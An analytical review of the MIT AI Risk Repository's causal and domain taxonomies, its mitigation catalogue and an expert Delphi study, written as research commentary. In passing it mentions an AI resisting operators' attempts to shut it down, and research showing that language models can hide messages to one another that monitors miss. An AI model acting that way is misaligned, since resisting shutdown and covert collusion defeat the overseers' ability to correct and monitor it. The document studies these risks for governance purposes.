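| Variable | Level | First edition, 2024 | Published paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 34% | 38% |
| | AI | 51% | 42% |
| | Other | 15% | about 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 35% |
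| | Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| | Other | 27% | about 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 10% | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | 65% | 62% |
| | Other | 24% | about 25% |

The 2026 paper gives the human share as 37% in one place and 38% in another, and its counts of coded and uncoded risks do not add up to 1,725. The first edition's counts add up to 776, one short of the stated total. These discrepancies are too small to affect the overall picture.

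Two combinations stood out in the first edition. Unintentional harm by AI systems after deployment (roughly, accidents) made up 18% of the risks, and intentional harm by people after deployment (roughly, misuse) made up 17%. Of the 41 documents with classifiable risks, 37 mentioned post-deployment risks and only 22 mentioned pre-deployment risks.

### Whether regulators can rely on the shares

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use this breakdown to decide where to intervene. For example, because 62% of the risks fall after deployment, a regulator might put most of its effort into monitoring released systems.

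The figures do not support that conclusion because they show how often authors described a risk in a certain way, and harm may follow a different pattern. Longer frameworks also affect the figures more than shorter ones.

The results depend heavily on which documents the team includes. The share of risks attributed to AI fell from 51% to 42% between editions as the team added 31 documents, but this doesn't mean that AI systems became less likely to cause harm. A simple test would be to recalculate the shares without the longest documents, much as Carroll and colleagues checked whether their findings held after removing poorly reported studies.

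How a risk is worded matters even more. Of the entries on unfair discrimination, 71% attribute the risk to AI, 13% attribute it to people, and only 16% place it before deployment. Yet the team's own description of discrimination starts with people, who hold prejudices, program the systems, supply the training data and decide how to process it. A regulator who relied on the percentages would concentrate on what released systems do and could neglect how companies collect their data, where the problem often begins.

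A regulator could not tell when to act from figures on causes, even accurate ones, because much of the harm that appears after release is easiest to prevent before it. For example, a developer can remove home addresses from the training text more easily than anyone can retrieve them once a model has repeated them to strangers.

The taxonomy is more useful for searching. An official drafting rules for tests before release can find the risks that authors trace to development, read the original passages and check whether the draft has missed any. This does not depend on the percentages. The official would also need to read the entries marked "Other" and some of those marked post-deployment.

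### When people and AI both contribute

A more basic objection is that many harms have human and AI causes that work together. For example, a diagnostic system might misread a scan, and a tired doctor who has come to trust the system might approve the result without checking it. Either a correct reading or a careful check would have prevented the harm. Hospital managers may also have contributed by cutting the time allowed for each scan. A coder who has to label the cause as either human or AI will leave out part of the explanation.

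The Repository's results suggest that this is common in some areas. For risks in which people rely too much on AI or use it unsafely, coders named humans as the cause in 45% of entries, AI in 23% and "Other" in 32%. They chose "Other" for half the entries on the loss of human agency and autonomy. Slattery and colleagues suggest that researchers may disagree about these risks, or that the risks may be more complex than others. They also list as a limitation that the taxonomy does not fully capture interactions between people and AI.

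The simpler design's categories do not overlap, so they are easier to count and filter, and a coder can apply its three short questions to almost any document. But the "Other" level is a poor substitute for a joint cause, because it covers both careful explanations of how a doctor and a machine fail together and descriptions too vague to name either.

The team's first version had a "Both" level for every variable, which they dropped while simplifying. Restoring it would separate joint causes from vague descriptions, and coders would need to reread only the entries marked "Other". A "Both" level would still not show who did what first, or who could most easily have prevented the harm. To record that, coders would need a sequence of contributing causes for each risk, but many published frameworks do not describe risks in enough detail to supply one.

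## Classifying risks by kind of harm

The team's second classification, the Domain Taxonomy, sorts the same entries by the hazard or harm they describe, whatever the cause. It has 7 domains and 24 subdomains, and coders classified 1,506 of the 1,725 entries (87%) under it.

### From six areas to seven domains

The team's starting point, the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, grew out of their longer report, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), which gathered possible risks from many disciplines so that people could act on problems before they arose. The 2022 version has six areas:

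- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of personal data
- misinformation harms
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction harms, such as misplaced trust in a chatbot
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

Slattery and colleagues chose this taxonomy because its categories were among the most comprehensive they had found and Weidinger's group had refined them over several publications. The taxonomy and its related papers were also among the most cited in the collection. By November 2025, Google Scholar listed 1,106 citations of the 2021 report and 668 of the 2022 paper. A common vocabulary spreads more easily if many readers already know its terms, although citations do not show that the categories are sound.

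Weidinger's group had only language models in mind, so many risks from other documents did not fit. The most common misfits were:

- failures of an AI system itself, such as a hospital system that puts patients in the wrong order for treatment
- weaknesses in a system's security, where attackers target the AI instead of using it against someone else
- reckless competition between developers or countries, and the failure of governments to keep up

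The team created a seventh domain for system failures, widened "information hazards" into privacy and security, and added competition and governance to the socioeconomic area. In the last of three coding rounds, they noticed that the subdomain for AI systems with goals of their own mixed what a system does with what it can do, so they moved dangerous capabilities into a separate subdomain. They also moved autonomous weapons from a separate category into the one for cyberattacks and other weapons, because the team thinks the risk comes mostly from decisions by the people who control them.

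The table shows the final version. The fourth column shows whether the team found the subdomain in Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy. The last column gives the share of documents with at least one risk in the subdomain, excluding the two documents with no classifiable risks.

| Domain | Subdomain | What it covers | In Weidinger (2022) | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination & toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Unequal treatment or demeaning portrayal of social groups | Yes | 63% |
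| | Exposure to toxic content | Hateful, violent, sexual or otherwise harmful output | Yes | 33% |
| | Unequal performance across groups | Systems that work worse for some people, such as speakers of certain languages | Yes | 16% |
| Privacy & security | Compromise of privacy | Leaks or correct guesses of sensitive information | Yes | 56% |
| | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Weak points that let attackers manipulate AI systems | No | 34% |
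| Misinformation | False or misleading information | Falsehoods that a system spreads by accident | Yes | 37% |
| | Pollution of the information ecosystem | Personalised content that erodes a shared sense of reality | No | 16% |
| Malicious actors & misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Propaganda, censorship and mass monitoring | Yes | 51% |
| | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Malware, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical weapons | Yes | 60% |
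| | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Impersonation, blackmail, cheating and sexual deepfakes | Yes | 37% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | Misplaced trust in AI or emotional dependence on it | Yes | 33% |
| | Loss of human agency and autonomy | People handing important decisions to AI | No | 34% |
| Socioeconomic & environmental harms | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | Control of AI by a few companies or states | Yes | 41% |
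| | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Job losses, worse jobs and wider inequality | Yes | 44% |
| | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | AI substitutes for art, writing and other creative work | Yes | 32% |
| | Competitive dynamics | Races that reward speed over safety | No | 21% |
| | Governance failure | Laws and oversight that lag behind the technology | No | 27% |
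| | Environmental harm | Energy use, emissions and the materials in hardware | Yes | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures & limitations | AI pursuing its own goals | Behaviour in conflict with human goals or values | No | 49% |
| | Dangerous capabilities | Abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm | No | 26% |
| | Lack of capability or robustness | Failure at the intended task or in unfamiliar conditions | No | 56% |
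| | Lack of transparency or interpretability | Decisions that people cannot explain or check | No | 30% |
| | AI welfare and rights | Mistreatment of AI systems that may have feelings | No | 3% |
| | Multi-agent risks | Harm from AI systems interacting with one another | No | 7% |

Thirteen subdomains come from Weidinger's taxonomy and 11 are additions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website numbers the subdomains on weapons and fraud in the opposite order from the paper, so citing them by name is safer.

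The new terms separate the two meanings of "privacy". Leaks of personal details fall under privacy and security, while state surveillance falls under malicious actors.

Others do not always adopt the Repository's terms. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, includes a summary of the Repository that lists seven domains under different names, such as "fairness and bias" and "societal well-being". None of them is for malicious use, which 73% of the documents in the Repository discuss.

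The seventh domain is hard to defend as a single category. It includes an unreliable medical AI, an AI that resists its operators' attempts to shut it down, and the possible suffering of an AI itself. The team kept Weidinger's six areas almost unchanged and put most of the risks that didn't fit them into this new domain, which now has 26% of all entries, more than any other. If the team had started from a different taxonomy, such as one written for robots or medical devices, it would probably have divided system failures more finely and treated the harms of chatbots more briefly.

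The label "system safety" can therefore mislead. Slattery and colleagues report that 56 documents (78%) discuss this domain, but 19 of those mention neither AI systems with goals of their own nor dangerous capabilities. Most of the 19 are counted because they discuss unreliable or opaque systems. Readers who associate AI safety with loss of control would overestimate how many frameworks deal with loss of control.

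### Adding a subdomain for multi-agent risks

The MIT AI Risk Initiative listed 23 subdomains in December 2024. Version 3 added a twenty-fourth, multi-agent risks, in April 2025. In *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, the British law firm Burges Salmon described the new subdomain as "reflecting recent developments" in research on how AI agents interact.

The team based its description largely on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues that was among the documents added in that version. It distinguishes three ways in which a group of systems can fail, even if each is safe by itself:

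- **Miscoordination:** the systems share a goal but get in one another's way. In one experiment, some driving models had learned American customs for giving way to emergency vehicles and others had learned Indian customs. They blocked the road in 77.5% of scenarios, although all of them were trying to clear it.
- **Conflict:** systems with different goals compete in harmful ways, for example by escalating a military dispute.
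- **Collusion:** systems cooperate when people do not want them to. Researchers have shown that advanced language models can hide messages to each other in ordinary text, and that equally capable monitoring systems miss them.

Only five documents (7%) have entries in this subdomain. All five were added in version 3 or 4, and they make up 28% of the 18 documents added since the team created the category. None of the 56 earlier documents has an entry there. Either they never raised the subject, or the team did not go back and reclassify their risks, in which case 7% is too low.

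### Where to put an AI-designed biological weapon

Suppose a framework includes the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. This risk fits the subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons, which covers the use of AI to develop new weapons, including biological ones. It also fits the subdomain for dangerous capabilities, whose description includes models that give a person step-by-step guidance on making weapons. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks span several domains, but their coders put each entry only in the most relevant category.

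How a coder classifies the risk of AI-designed viruses depends largely on the wording. A coder would probably file "terrorists could use AI to design a virus" under weapons and "advanced models may learn to design viruses" under dangerous capabilities, although an epidemic would do the same harm in both cases. The April 2025 results fit this pattern, with coders naming people as the cause in 76% of the weapons entries and AI in 91% of the dangerous capabilities entries. The boundary between the two subdomains therefore partly repeats the Causal Taxonomy's classification of risks by who or what causes them.

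Coders could assign each entry to only one category, which affects some counts much more than others. The weapons and dangerous capabilities subdomains each have about 5% of all entries. The team's tables put 43 documents under weapons, 19 under dangerous capabilities, 13 under both and 49 under at least one. If coders could choose several categories, the share of documents under weapons could rise from 60% to 68% at most, because only six documents are now under dangerous capabilities alone. The share under dangerous capabilities could rise from 26% to 68%, because 30 documents are now under weapons alone. Someone who saw only the 26% might wrongly conclude that three-quarters of the documents ignore the possibility that AI could help people cause mass harm.

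The rule also lowers the count for misinformation, which appears in 47% of documents, the smallest share for any domain. The team used that domain mainly for falsehoods that spread by accident and put deliberate disinformation under malicious actors. About two-thirds of the documents have an entry under misinformation or under large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence, though some of these discuss only surveillance.

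Under this rule each entry counts once, so the shares add up to 100%. The team could keep this benefit and still record a second category in a separate column. Until then, anyone searching the database for biological weapons needs to look in both places.

These counts also depend on one person's judgement of each entry. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally tested whether independent users can classify risks reliably, and people are most likely to disagree about borderline risks like this one.

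### How much of the list each framework covers

The average framework discusses about 8 of the 24 subdomains, and only 16 of the 72 documents cover at least half. The broadest, a 2024 review by Gipiškis and colleagues of the risks of general-purpose AI, covers 20, omitting unequal performance, pollution of the information ecosystem, the devaluation of human effort and AI welfare. Two documents cover a single subdomain each.

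| | First edition, 2024 | Published paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with classifiable risks | 41 | 72 |
| Subdomains | 23 | 24 |
| Average coverage | 34% (7.8 subdomains) | 35% (8.4 subdomains) |
| Widest coverage | 16 subdomains | 20 subdomains |

The average number of subdomains covered per document has hardly changed since the first edition, but the 31 documents the team has added since then are somewhat broader, covering 9.3 on average. This may be partly because more of them are government reports and reviews of general-purpose AI, which set out to describe the whole field. Broad coverage is still uncommon, even among documents that the team selected because they dealt with more than one kind of risk.

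Coverage measures only whether a framework mentions a subject, so a document with one sentence on environmental harm counts the same as one with a chapter on it. The single-category rule can understate coverage, because a passage about two subjects counts towards only one.

The share of entries is no better a measure of attention. Toxic content has 8% of all entries, as much as any other subdomain, but appears in only a third of documents. Unfair discrimination has 6% of entries and appears in 63% of documents. The most likely explanation is that chatbot tests divide toxic content into many types, such as insults, hate speech and sexual material, while most documents list discrimination as one or two risks.

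### What the gaps mean

The team originally saw thin coverage as a warning. At the launch, MIT CSAIL quoted Slattery's worry that decision-makers would rely on incomplete lists and "develop collective blind spots". In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, Neil Thompson said more cautiously that the team wanted to notice if everyone focused on one type of risk and overlooked others "of similar importance". The Repository cannot show whether two risks are similarly important, which is one reason the team later asked experts to rank the subdomains.

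AI welfare looks like the clearest case of neglect. Only two documents discuss it. One is a 2016 literature review by Meek and colleagues, so the idea is not new. The other is a 2025 taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues, including Slattery. Uuk and Slattery also co-wrote the Repository paper, so the only outside framework that discusses AI welfare is a decade old. Slattery and colleagues think the subject deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out that advanced systems have feelings. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* also named AI welfare as an example of the underrepresented risks that the Repository can help people find.

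The inclusion rules make the gap look larger than it is. The team excluded documents about a single kind of risk, so *Taking AI welfare seriously*, a 2024 report by Long and colleagues, is not in the database, although the Repository paper cites it. The 3% therefore shows that general frameworks rarely cover the subject, but it is a poor measure of how much research exists. The team did make an exception for Hammond's report, which covers only multi-agent risks. There is a reasonable case for treating the two reports differently, because Hammond and colleagues classify many separate risks, but a similar exception for Long's report would have raised the number of documents on AI welfare from two to three.

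Novelty better explains the low coverage of multi-agent risks. Until recently, few people used AI agents that could interact with one another, and the subdomain dates only from April 2025. Coverage will probably rise as authors write frameworks with such systems in mind.

In many other cases, authors left a subject out because it did not suit their purpose. *Do-Not-Answer* and *Safety Nudges*, two papers outside the Repository, illustrate this by comparing their own lists with Weidinger's taxonomy and explaining what they left out.

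*Do-Not-Answer* (2023) presents a set of questions that a responsible chatbot should refuse. It keeps five of Weidinger's areas and excludes the sixth, on automation, unequal access and environmental harm, on the grounds that it studies models that handle only text and cannot operate other software. That reason is weak, since such a model still uses electricity and can still replace a writer. A better reason would be that nobody can measure a model's effect on employment by asking it a question and checking whether it refuses.

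*Safety Nudges* (2026) makes almost the same argument. It lists problems that can appear in a conversation with a chatbot, and excludes job losses, unequal access and environmental costs "by design" because a single conversation generally cannot establish them. To check the list, three people independently labelled each of 100 real conversations. They marked 111 problems in all and needed the category "other" for only four (3.6%).

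This list would have obvious gaps compared with the Repository, but it works well for its purpose. The check is also limited, because people given a list of problems may not notice one that is missing from it. Even so, a category for carbon emissions would not have helped anyone label the conversations.

The average framework covers only a third of the subdomains, probably mainly because many frameworks are meant to cover only some kinds of risk. A gap matters more when a document claims to be comprehensive, or when a regulator or company relies on it alone. Slattery and colleagues could make their statistics more useful by recording what each document set out to cover and reporting gaps in general frameworks separately from those in specialised ones.

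The MIT AI Risk Repository team also used a language model to sort a collection of AI governance documents, such as laws and policies, into the same subdomains. AI welfare and multi-agent risks were again among the least covered. So was environmental harm, although 38% of the risk frameworks discuss it. A framework can describe a harm that no one has taken responsibility for dealing with, so good coverage in the Repository does not mean that a risk is under control.

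### Differences inside a category

A subdomain can look well covered even when its documents discuss quite different things. Toxic content includes both profanity and child sexual abuse material. Fraud and manipulation includes both students handing in AI-written essays and criminals blackmailing people with fake sexual images. The capability and robustness subdomain includes systems that lack a skill, fail in unfamiliar conditions, can be confused by small disturbances in their input, or have undetected bugs.

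Coghlan and Parker's 2023 article on harm to animals distinguishes deliberate harms that society accepts, deliberate harms that it condemns, accidental harms, and benefits that animals miss out on. The Domain Taxonomy has no category for any of these, so the team filed the whole article under environmental harm, a subdomain that it defines by the energy use of data centres and the materials in hardware. Someone browsing the categories would find the article among entries on electricity and cooling water, and no one could tell from the statistics alone that the Repository covers harm to animals.

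This matters less for people searching the database, who can read each entry in its author's words, than for companies that follow Slattery and colleagues' recommendation to use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when reviewing a product. A company that filters swear words could tick off "toxic content" without having tested whether its image generator produces illegal material. Reviewers can reduce this problem by reading the entries in each subdomain and listing the separate risks that apply to the product before ticking anything off.

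Adding subdomains would show more of the differences between risks, but it would make the list longer and create more borderline cases. Separating dangerous capabilities from AI systems' own goals clarified the distinction between ability and behaviour, but it created the overlap with weapons. The team said in December 2024 that it might add or remove categories in a major update during 2025. It has since added only one subdomain, multi-agent risks.

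## Cataloguing ways to reduce the risks

Slattery originally wanted a list of risks to help the team study how organisations respond to AI, and the team later listed the responses too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative published the first version on 28 July 2025 in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025). In December, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) published a revised account as a paper with the same title. Its seven authors include Saeri, Graham and Noetel from Queensland.

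The catalogue held 831 mitigations from 13 documents, in 4 categories and 23 subcategories. The team called it preliminary and planned to revise it after a fuller review.

### Thirteen documents

The team used a rapid evidence scan, which is faster and less exhaustive than the review behind the Repository. They started with documents they knew from earlier work, checked the reference lists, and looked for publications by prominent authors and organisations, partly through social media. They included documents that proposed a framework or other structured list of mitigations. They screened candidates informally and did no systematic search, so the number of suitable documents they missed is unknown.

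All 13 documents date from 2023 to 2025. They include the *International AI Safety Report*, a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a California bill and a Future of Life Institute index comparing AI companies. Two government documents supplied 45% of the entries, with 203 coming from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and 170 from a British paper on safety processes for advanced AI. The California bill supplied 10.

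The selection partly reflects the team's own circle, since Risto Uuk and Stephen Casper, lead authors of two of the documents, also co-wrote the Repository paper. Most of the documents came from the United States, the EU or Britain and dealt with companies that build or release the most capable general-purpose systems. The team excluded mitigations for particular industries, so a hospital buying a diagnostic tool would find little written for it, and a patient wanting to challenge the tool's result would find even less. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the lack of attention to buyers, users, regulators and affected communities.

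### What people and language models each did

For each mitigation the researchers recorded an identifier, a name and a description, using the source's own words where they could. They extracted the mitigations from four documents first and tried five ways of grouping them:

- by stage of risk management, such as identifying a risk or assessing it
- by stage in the life of an AI system, from design to use
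- by who carries out the mitigation or is affected by it
- by the risk it addresses
- by whether it changes the technology or people's behaviour

The team combined the second and last approaches because together these fitted the most mitigations. They then revised the categories three times, testing each new version on another document. The method resembles the one behind the Repository's taxonomies, except that the team did not start from a single published scheme.

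The researchers had planned to rely heavily on language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They gave a model a document and asked it to list the mitigations. Partway through the project, they found that the models sometimes missed mitigations, merged several into one or invented some. People therefore went back through the documents to check every entry. The models were more useful for sorting. Given the draft taxonomy and a mitigation, a model proposed a subcategory with a confidence score and a reason, and a researcher accepted or changed the proposal.

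This was a sensible way to divide the work, though reading a plausible reason for one category makes a researcher more likely to choose it. The team used models from the first half of 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how well newer models would do the same work.

The final scheme covered 815 of the 831 mitigations (98%). That is weak evidence for the scheme, because the team had revised it to fit some of the same documents and had chosen breadth over coherence. Most of the other 16 were vague, such as "avoiding hype". A few documents recommended a good "safety culture", which the researchers could not classify because it is a condition of an organisation rather than an action. It may still matter more than many of the actions, since it affects whether staff follow written procedures.

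### The four categories

Governance and oversight covers who makes decisions in an organisation and how others hold them to account. Technical and security measures change or protect the AI system. Operational process covers how an organisation tests, releases and monitors a system. Transparency and accountability covers what the organisation tells outsiders and lets them check. The table shows how many mitigations each subcategory contains and how many of the 13 documents mention it.

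| Category | Subcategory | Examples | Mitigations | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance & oversight (248) | Board structure and oversight | Risk committees, power to veto a release | 35 | 8 |
| | Risk management | Registers of risks, independent assessments | 125 | 13 |
| | Conflict of interest protections | Plans to redistribute windfall profits | 8 | 3 |
| | Whistleblower reporting and protection | Anonymous reporting channels | 10 | 7 |
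| | Safety decision frameworks | Agreed conditions for pausing a release | 31 | 11 |
| | Environmental impact management | Tracking energy use and emissions | 11 | 5 |
| | Societal impact assessment | Assessing effects on fundamental rights | 28 | 7 |
| Technical & security (101) | Model and infrastructure security | Protecting model files from theft | 32 | 11 |
| | Model alignment | Training a model on human feedback | 9 | 5 |
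| | Model safety engineering | Filtering requests and answers | 38 | 7 |
| | Content safety controls | Watermarking AI-generated media | 22 | 6 |
| Operational process (295) | Testing and auditing | Outside audits, rewards for finding flaws | 127 | 12 |
| | Data governance | Removing harmful training data | 57 | 7 |
| | Access management | Checking customers' identities | 23 | 7 |
| | Staged deployment | Releasing a system to a few users first | 8 | 5 |
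| | Post-deployment monitoring | Automated detection of misuse | 50 | 9 |
| | Incident response and recovery | Emergency shutdown, safety drills | 30 | 9 |
| Transparency & accountability (171) | System documentation | Publishing a model's uses and limits | 37 | 10 |
| | Risk disclosure | Notifying a government before release | 44 | 11 |
| | Incident reporting | Sharing reports of near misses | 30 | 11 |
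| | Governance disclosure | Publishing a safety strategy | 24 | 9 |
| | Third-party system access | Access for outside researchers | 19 | 7 |
| | User rights and recourse | Appeals and explanations | 19 | 5 |

The subcategories under transparency and accountability add up to 173, two more than the total that the paper gives for the category.

Two subcategories, "testing and auditing" and "risk management", together hold 30% of the catalogue. Five others (conflicts of interest, staged deployment, alignment, whistleblowing and environmental impact) have only 46 entries combined, less than 6%.

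Protection for whistleblowers has 10 entries and data governance has 57, but each appears in 7 documents. A document can cover whistleblowing in one or two recommendations, while advice on data splits easily into many steps. The number of documents is therefore a better guide than the number of entries to how widely people recommend a type of measure, although 13 hand-picked documents are too few to show much.

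Model alignment means making an AI system follow human values and intentions. The team considered it fundamental to preventing catastrophes and were concerned that the documents rarely mentioned it. Their choice of documents probably explains most of this, because they collected frameworks for managing organisations, while researchers usually describe alignment methods in technical papers. The December paper cites a long survey of alignment research by Ji and colleagues, but that survey is not among the 13 documents. How often alignment appears also depends on its boundary with model safety engineering, a subcategory that includes training a model to resist manipulation, which many researchers would count as alignment.

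### The trouble with "risk management"

All 13 documents recommend risk management, but they use the term differently. Most of the definitions the team found include identifying and evaluating risks and acting to reduce them. NIST adds the rules and culture that support this work, and others add monitoring a system after its release. A 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues suggests that the term confused experts too. They asked people from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices, and "enterprise risk management" drew the most "I don't know" answers (26%).

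The team defined risk management as systematic methods for identifying, evaluating and managing AI risks. When they started classifying, they found that this definition covered very different actions, such as checking whether a company's safety framework is adequate, doing a formal engineering analysis of how a system could fail, and updating the checks an organisation makes before buying generative AI.

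The Repository was meant to help people avoid using one name for different things, and the same mistake can occur with the term "risk management". In its July report, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warned that an organisation could take almost any action related to risk and believe, or claim, that it was doing risk management. Two companies could both truthfully report that they manage AI risks, even if one had only appointed a committee and the other had tested its system and delayed the release.

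The researchers' definition of risk management made the problem worse. Every mitigation in the catalogue manages risk, so this subcategory overlaps with the other 22. They saw particular overlap with safety decision frameworks, risk disclosure and post-deployment monitoring. They considered making risk assessment a separate category and moving the actions that reduce risk elsewhere.

The testing and auditing subcategory has a milder form of the same problem. It includes red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but organisations use that term for many methods and disagree on who should do the testing. The researchers considered dividing the subcategory by when a test happens, who runs it or what it measures.

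### A comparison with real incidents

In March 2026, researchers in North Macedonia and the United States, including Irena Vodenska of Boston University, published the first outside test of the taxonomy. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) argued that the taxonomy was too theoretical because it drew only on published frameworks, and they compared it with what people did after AI systems had failed.

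The researchers collected 9,705 news articles from three public databases of AI incidents: the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. The language model GPT-5-mini read each article and was told to list only the responses the article described, without inferring any. About 71% of the articles mentioned at least one. The model then grouped these responses into new taxonomies, in batches of 2,000 incidents. The researchers compared the results with the MIT scheme by hand and made new categories for whatever did not match. Finally, the model labelled each article with up to five subcategories from the extended scheme.

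The extension added two subcategories to existing categories and seven more in four new categories:

| Category | New subcategory | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process | Incident investigation | Finding the root cause, internal reviews |
| Transparency & accountability | Training and supportive measures | Retraining staff, counselling victims |
| Corrective & restrictive actions (new) | System and feature restrictions | Disabling a feature, withdrawing a model |
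| | Usage and access limitations | Pausing a launch in one country |
| Legal, regulatory & enforcement actions (new) | Court and law enforcement interventions | Lawsuits, prosecutions, court orders |
| | Regulatory and policy measures | Government investigations, fines |
| Financial, economic & market controls (new) | Financial and compensation remedies | Compensation, sanctions |
| | Market access and commercial restrictions | Bans on buying a product |
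| Avoidance & denial (new) | Denial and defensive actions | Denying responsibility |

The model assigned 23,994 labels, of which 9,629 (40%) belonged to the new subcategories. Popchanovska and colleagues call this a 67% expansion, because 9,629 is 67% of the 14,365 labels in the old subcategories.

Even 40% is probably too high an estimate of what the original taxonomy missed. It already included emergency shutdowns under incident response and limits on who can use a system under access management, so some of the corrective and restrictive actions would have fit. Denial is also not a mitigation as Saeri and colleagues use the word, because it does not make harm less likely or less severe. Popchanovska and colleagues describe it as a way for companies to limit their liability. Their model also applied the term "mitigation" loosely. For an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, it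 listed YouTube's apology alongside the removal of more than 50 channels.

The accuracy of the labels is uncertain. The researchers reviewed 300 randomly selected articles and further samples as they improved their instructions to the model, but they report no accuracy rate. Different instructions changed each category's share by only 1 to 3 percentage points, which shows that the model was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes each time.

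The legal and financial categories fill a gap in the MIT scheme. For example, a court fined two lawyers a total of US$5,000 after they cited six cases that a chatbot had invented, and the scheme had no category for that penalty. Its sources mostly advise AI companies on what to do themselves, so they rarely cover courts or compensation. News articles have the opposite bias, because journalists report lawsuits and withdrawn products but seldom learn of a test that stopped a faulty system before release. A good catalogue therefore needs both types of source.

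### Plans for revision

In August, Lloyd George (2025) used *Explore the Frameworks in the AI Risk Mitigation Database* to announce slides with extracts from the 13 documents and said that the team was carrying out a systematic review. In the July report, the team had promised to revise the taxonomy after such a review, which would draw on peer-reviewed papers, other reports and expert advice. The team put the draft catalogue online in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, which linked each mitigation to its source and supporting evidence.

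The draft puts each mitigation in only one category, which can hide differences between measures. Suppose a company tests its model for knowledge of biological weapons, and a law requires another company to do the same. The taxonomy would put both under testing and auditing. If a second label recorded who acts, a legislator could find the law without reading through every kind of test. The team said that sorting by actor, and the other groupings they had tried and dropped, might still be worth exploring. Extra labels would require more judgements from coders, though, which could lead to more errors.

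The July report also listed three subjects for further research:

- which risks each mitigation is meant to address
- what buyers, regulators and people affected by AI can do, since the documents mostly advise developers
- which conditions inside an organisation reduce risk, such as staff feeling able to criticise unsafe practice

Linking each mitigation to the risks it addresses would probably be the most useful addition to the database, because a company worried about misinformation needs different measures from one worried about dangerous capabilities. Seven of the 13 documents, which supplied 65% of the entries, explicitly made these links, but the database had no field for them. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) want companies to state publicly which risks they face and which mitigations address them.

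A revision would also affect organisations that already use the taxonomy, such as Credo AI. Ian Eisenberg, the company's head of AI, told the MIT AI Risk Initiative that the taxonomy had shaped how the company organised its controls. Eisenberg also wrote one of the 13 source documents.

### Which measures work

The team included the measures in the 831 entries because a document proposed them, without checking whether they reduce risk. Saeri and colleagues note that their taxonomy does not evaluate how effective the measures are, what they cost or how they affect one another. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now asks AI assistants that answer questions about its data to separate mitigations from evidence that they work.

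How often a measure is recommended is poor evidence that it works. Framework writers read one another's work, so ten similar recommendations may all come from one influential report. Staged deployment has 8 entries and testing has 127, but releasing a system to a thousand people before a million could easily prevent more harm than most of those tests. Popchanovska and colleagues put the question of what works in their title, but they too counted responses without measuring whether harm fell afterwards.

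One of the 13 source documents, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), does cover effectiveness. It reports a survey of 76 experts about 27 measures taken from the literature. The experts judged whether each measure was technically feasible and how well it would reduce four types of risk: disruption of critical infrastructure; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and discrimination.

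The three measures that stood out were safety incident reporting and security information sharing, third-party audits before a model's release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that each would be effective against all four types of risk, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination.

Outside audits and risk assessments belong to the two subcategories of the taxonomy with the most entries, so the experts' views partly match the frameworks. But the survey covers specific measures, while the catalogue groups outside audits with every other kind of test, for 127 entries in all. Incident reporting has only 30 entries, yet the experts rated it as highly as the other two. The database included 28 entries from this survey but had no field for the ratings, which would have helped users choose between them.

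The ratings are still opinions, and experts may favour measures they often read about. Comparing outcomes at companies that adopt a measure with outcomes at similar companies that do not would give better evidence. That is feasible for common failures, such as chatbots that give customers false information, but not for catastrophes that have never occurred. For those, the team again relied on expert judgement, asking in their 2026 Delphi study how much harm would remain if people took "pragmatic" mitigations.

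## What 272 experts judged most dangerous

A regulator with a small staff has to choose which risks to work on, but the Repository does not show which are the most likely or severe. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact, and to put the most effort where they expect the most harm. In late 2025, the Queensland and MIT researchers asked 272 specialists to estimate the likelihood and severity of the risks in the Repository's 24 subdomains.

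### Three rounds of questions

Experts in a Delphi study answer anonymously, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. They also exchange written reasons between rounds, which helps them notice when they have misread a question. Saeri and colleagues collected the first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, they showed the experts charts of everyone's ratings along with unsigned comments. A language model summarised the comments, and experts could read the originals underneath.

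Participants needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as a post at an AI laboratory or policy institute, or at least three substantial publications on AI risk. Of the 272 experts, 269 had the work experience and 228 met both conditions. The panel came from 37 countries, and 214 members (79%) completed all three rounds.

The group of experts was less varied than its number of countries suggests. Of the 211 people whose region the team recorded, 79% were in North America or Europe, three were in Latin America or the Caribbean, and two were in Africa. Of those whose type of employer is known, 69% worked at universities or other research organisations. Only nine people worked for companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and 12 worked for governments.

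The team could track 826 invitations, sent to people in its own database or recommended by other participants, and 163 of those people (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel, up to 109 people, came through professional networks or a public volunteer form. The number of people who saw the form but did not volunteer is unknown.

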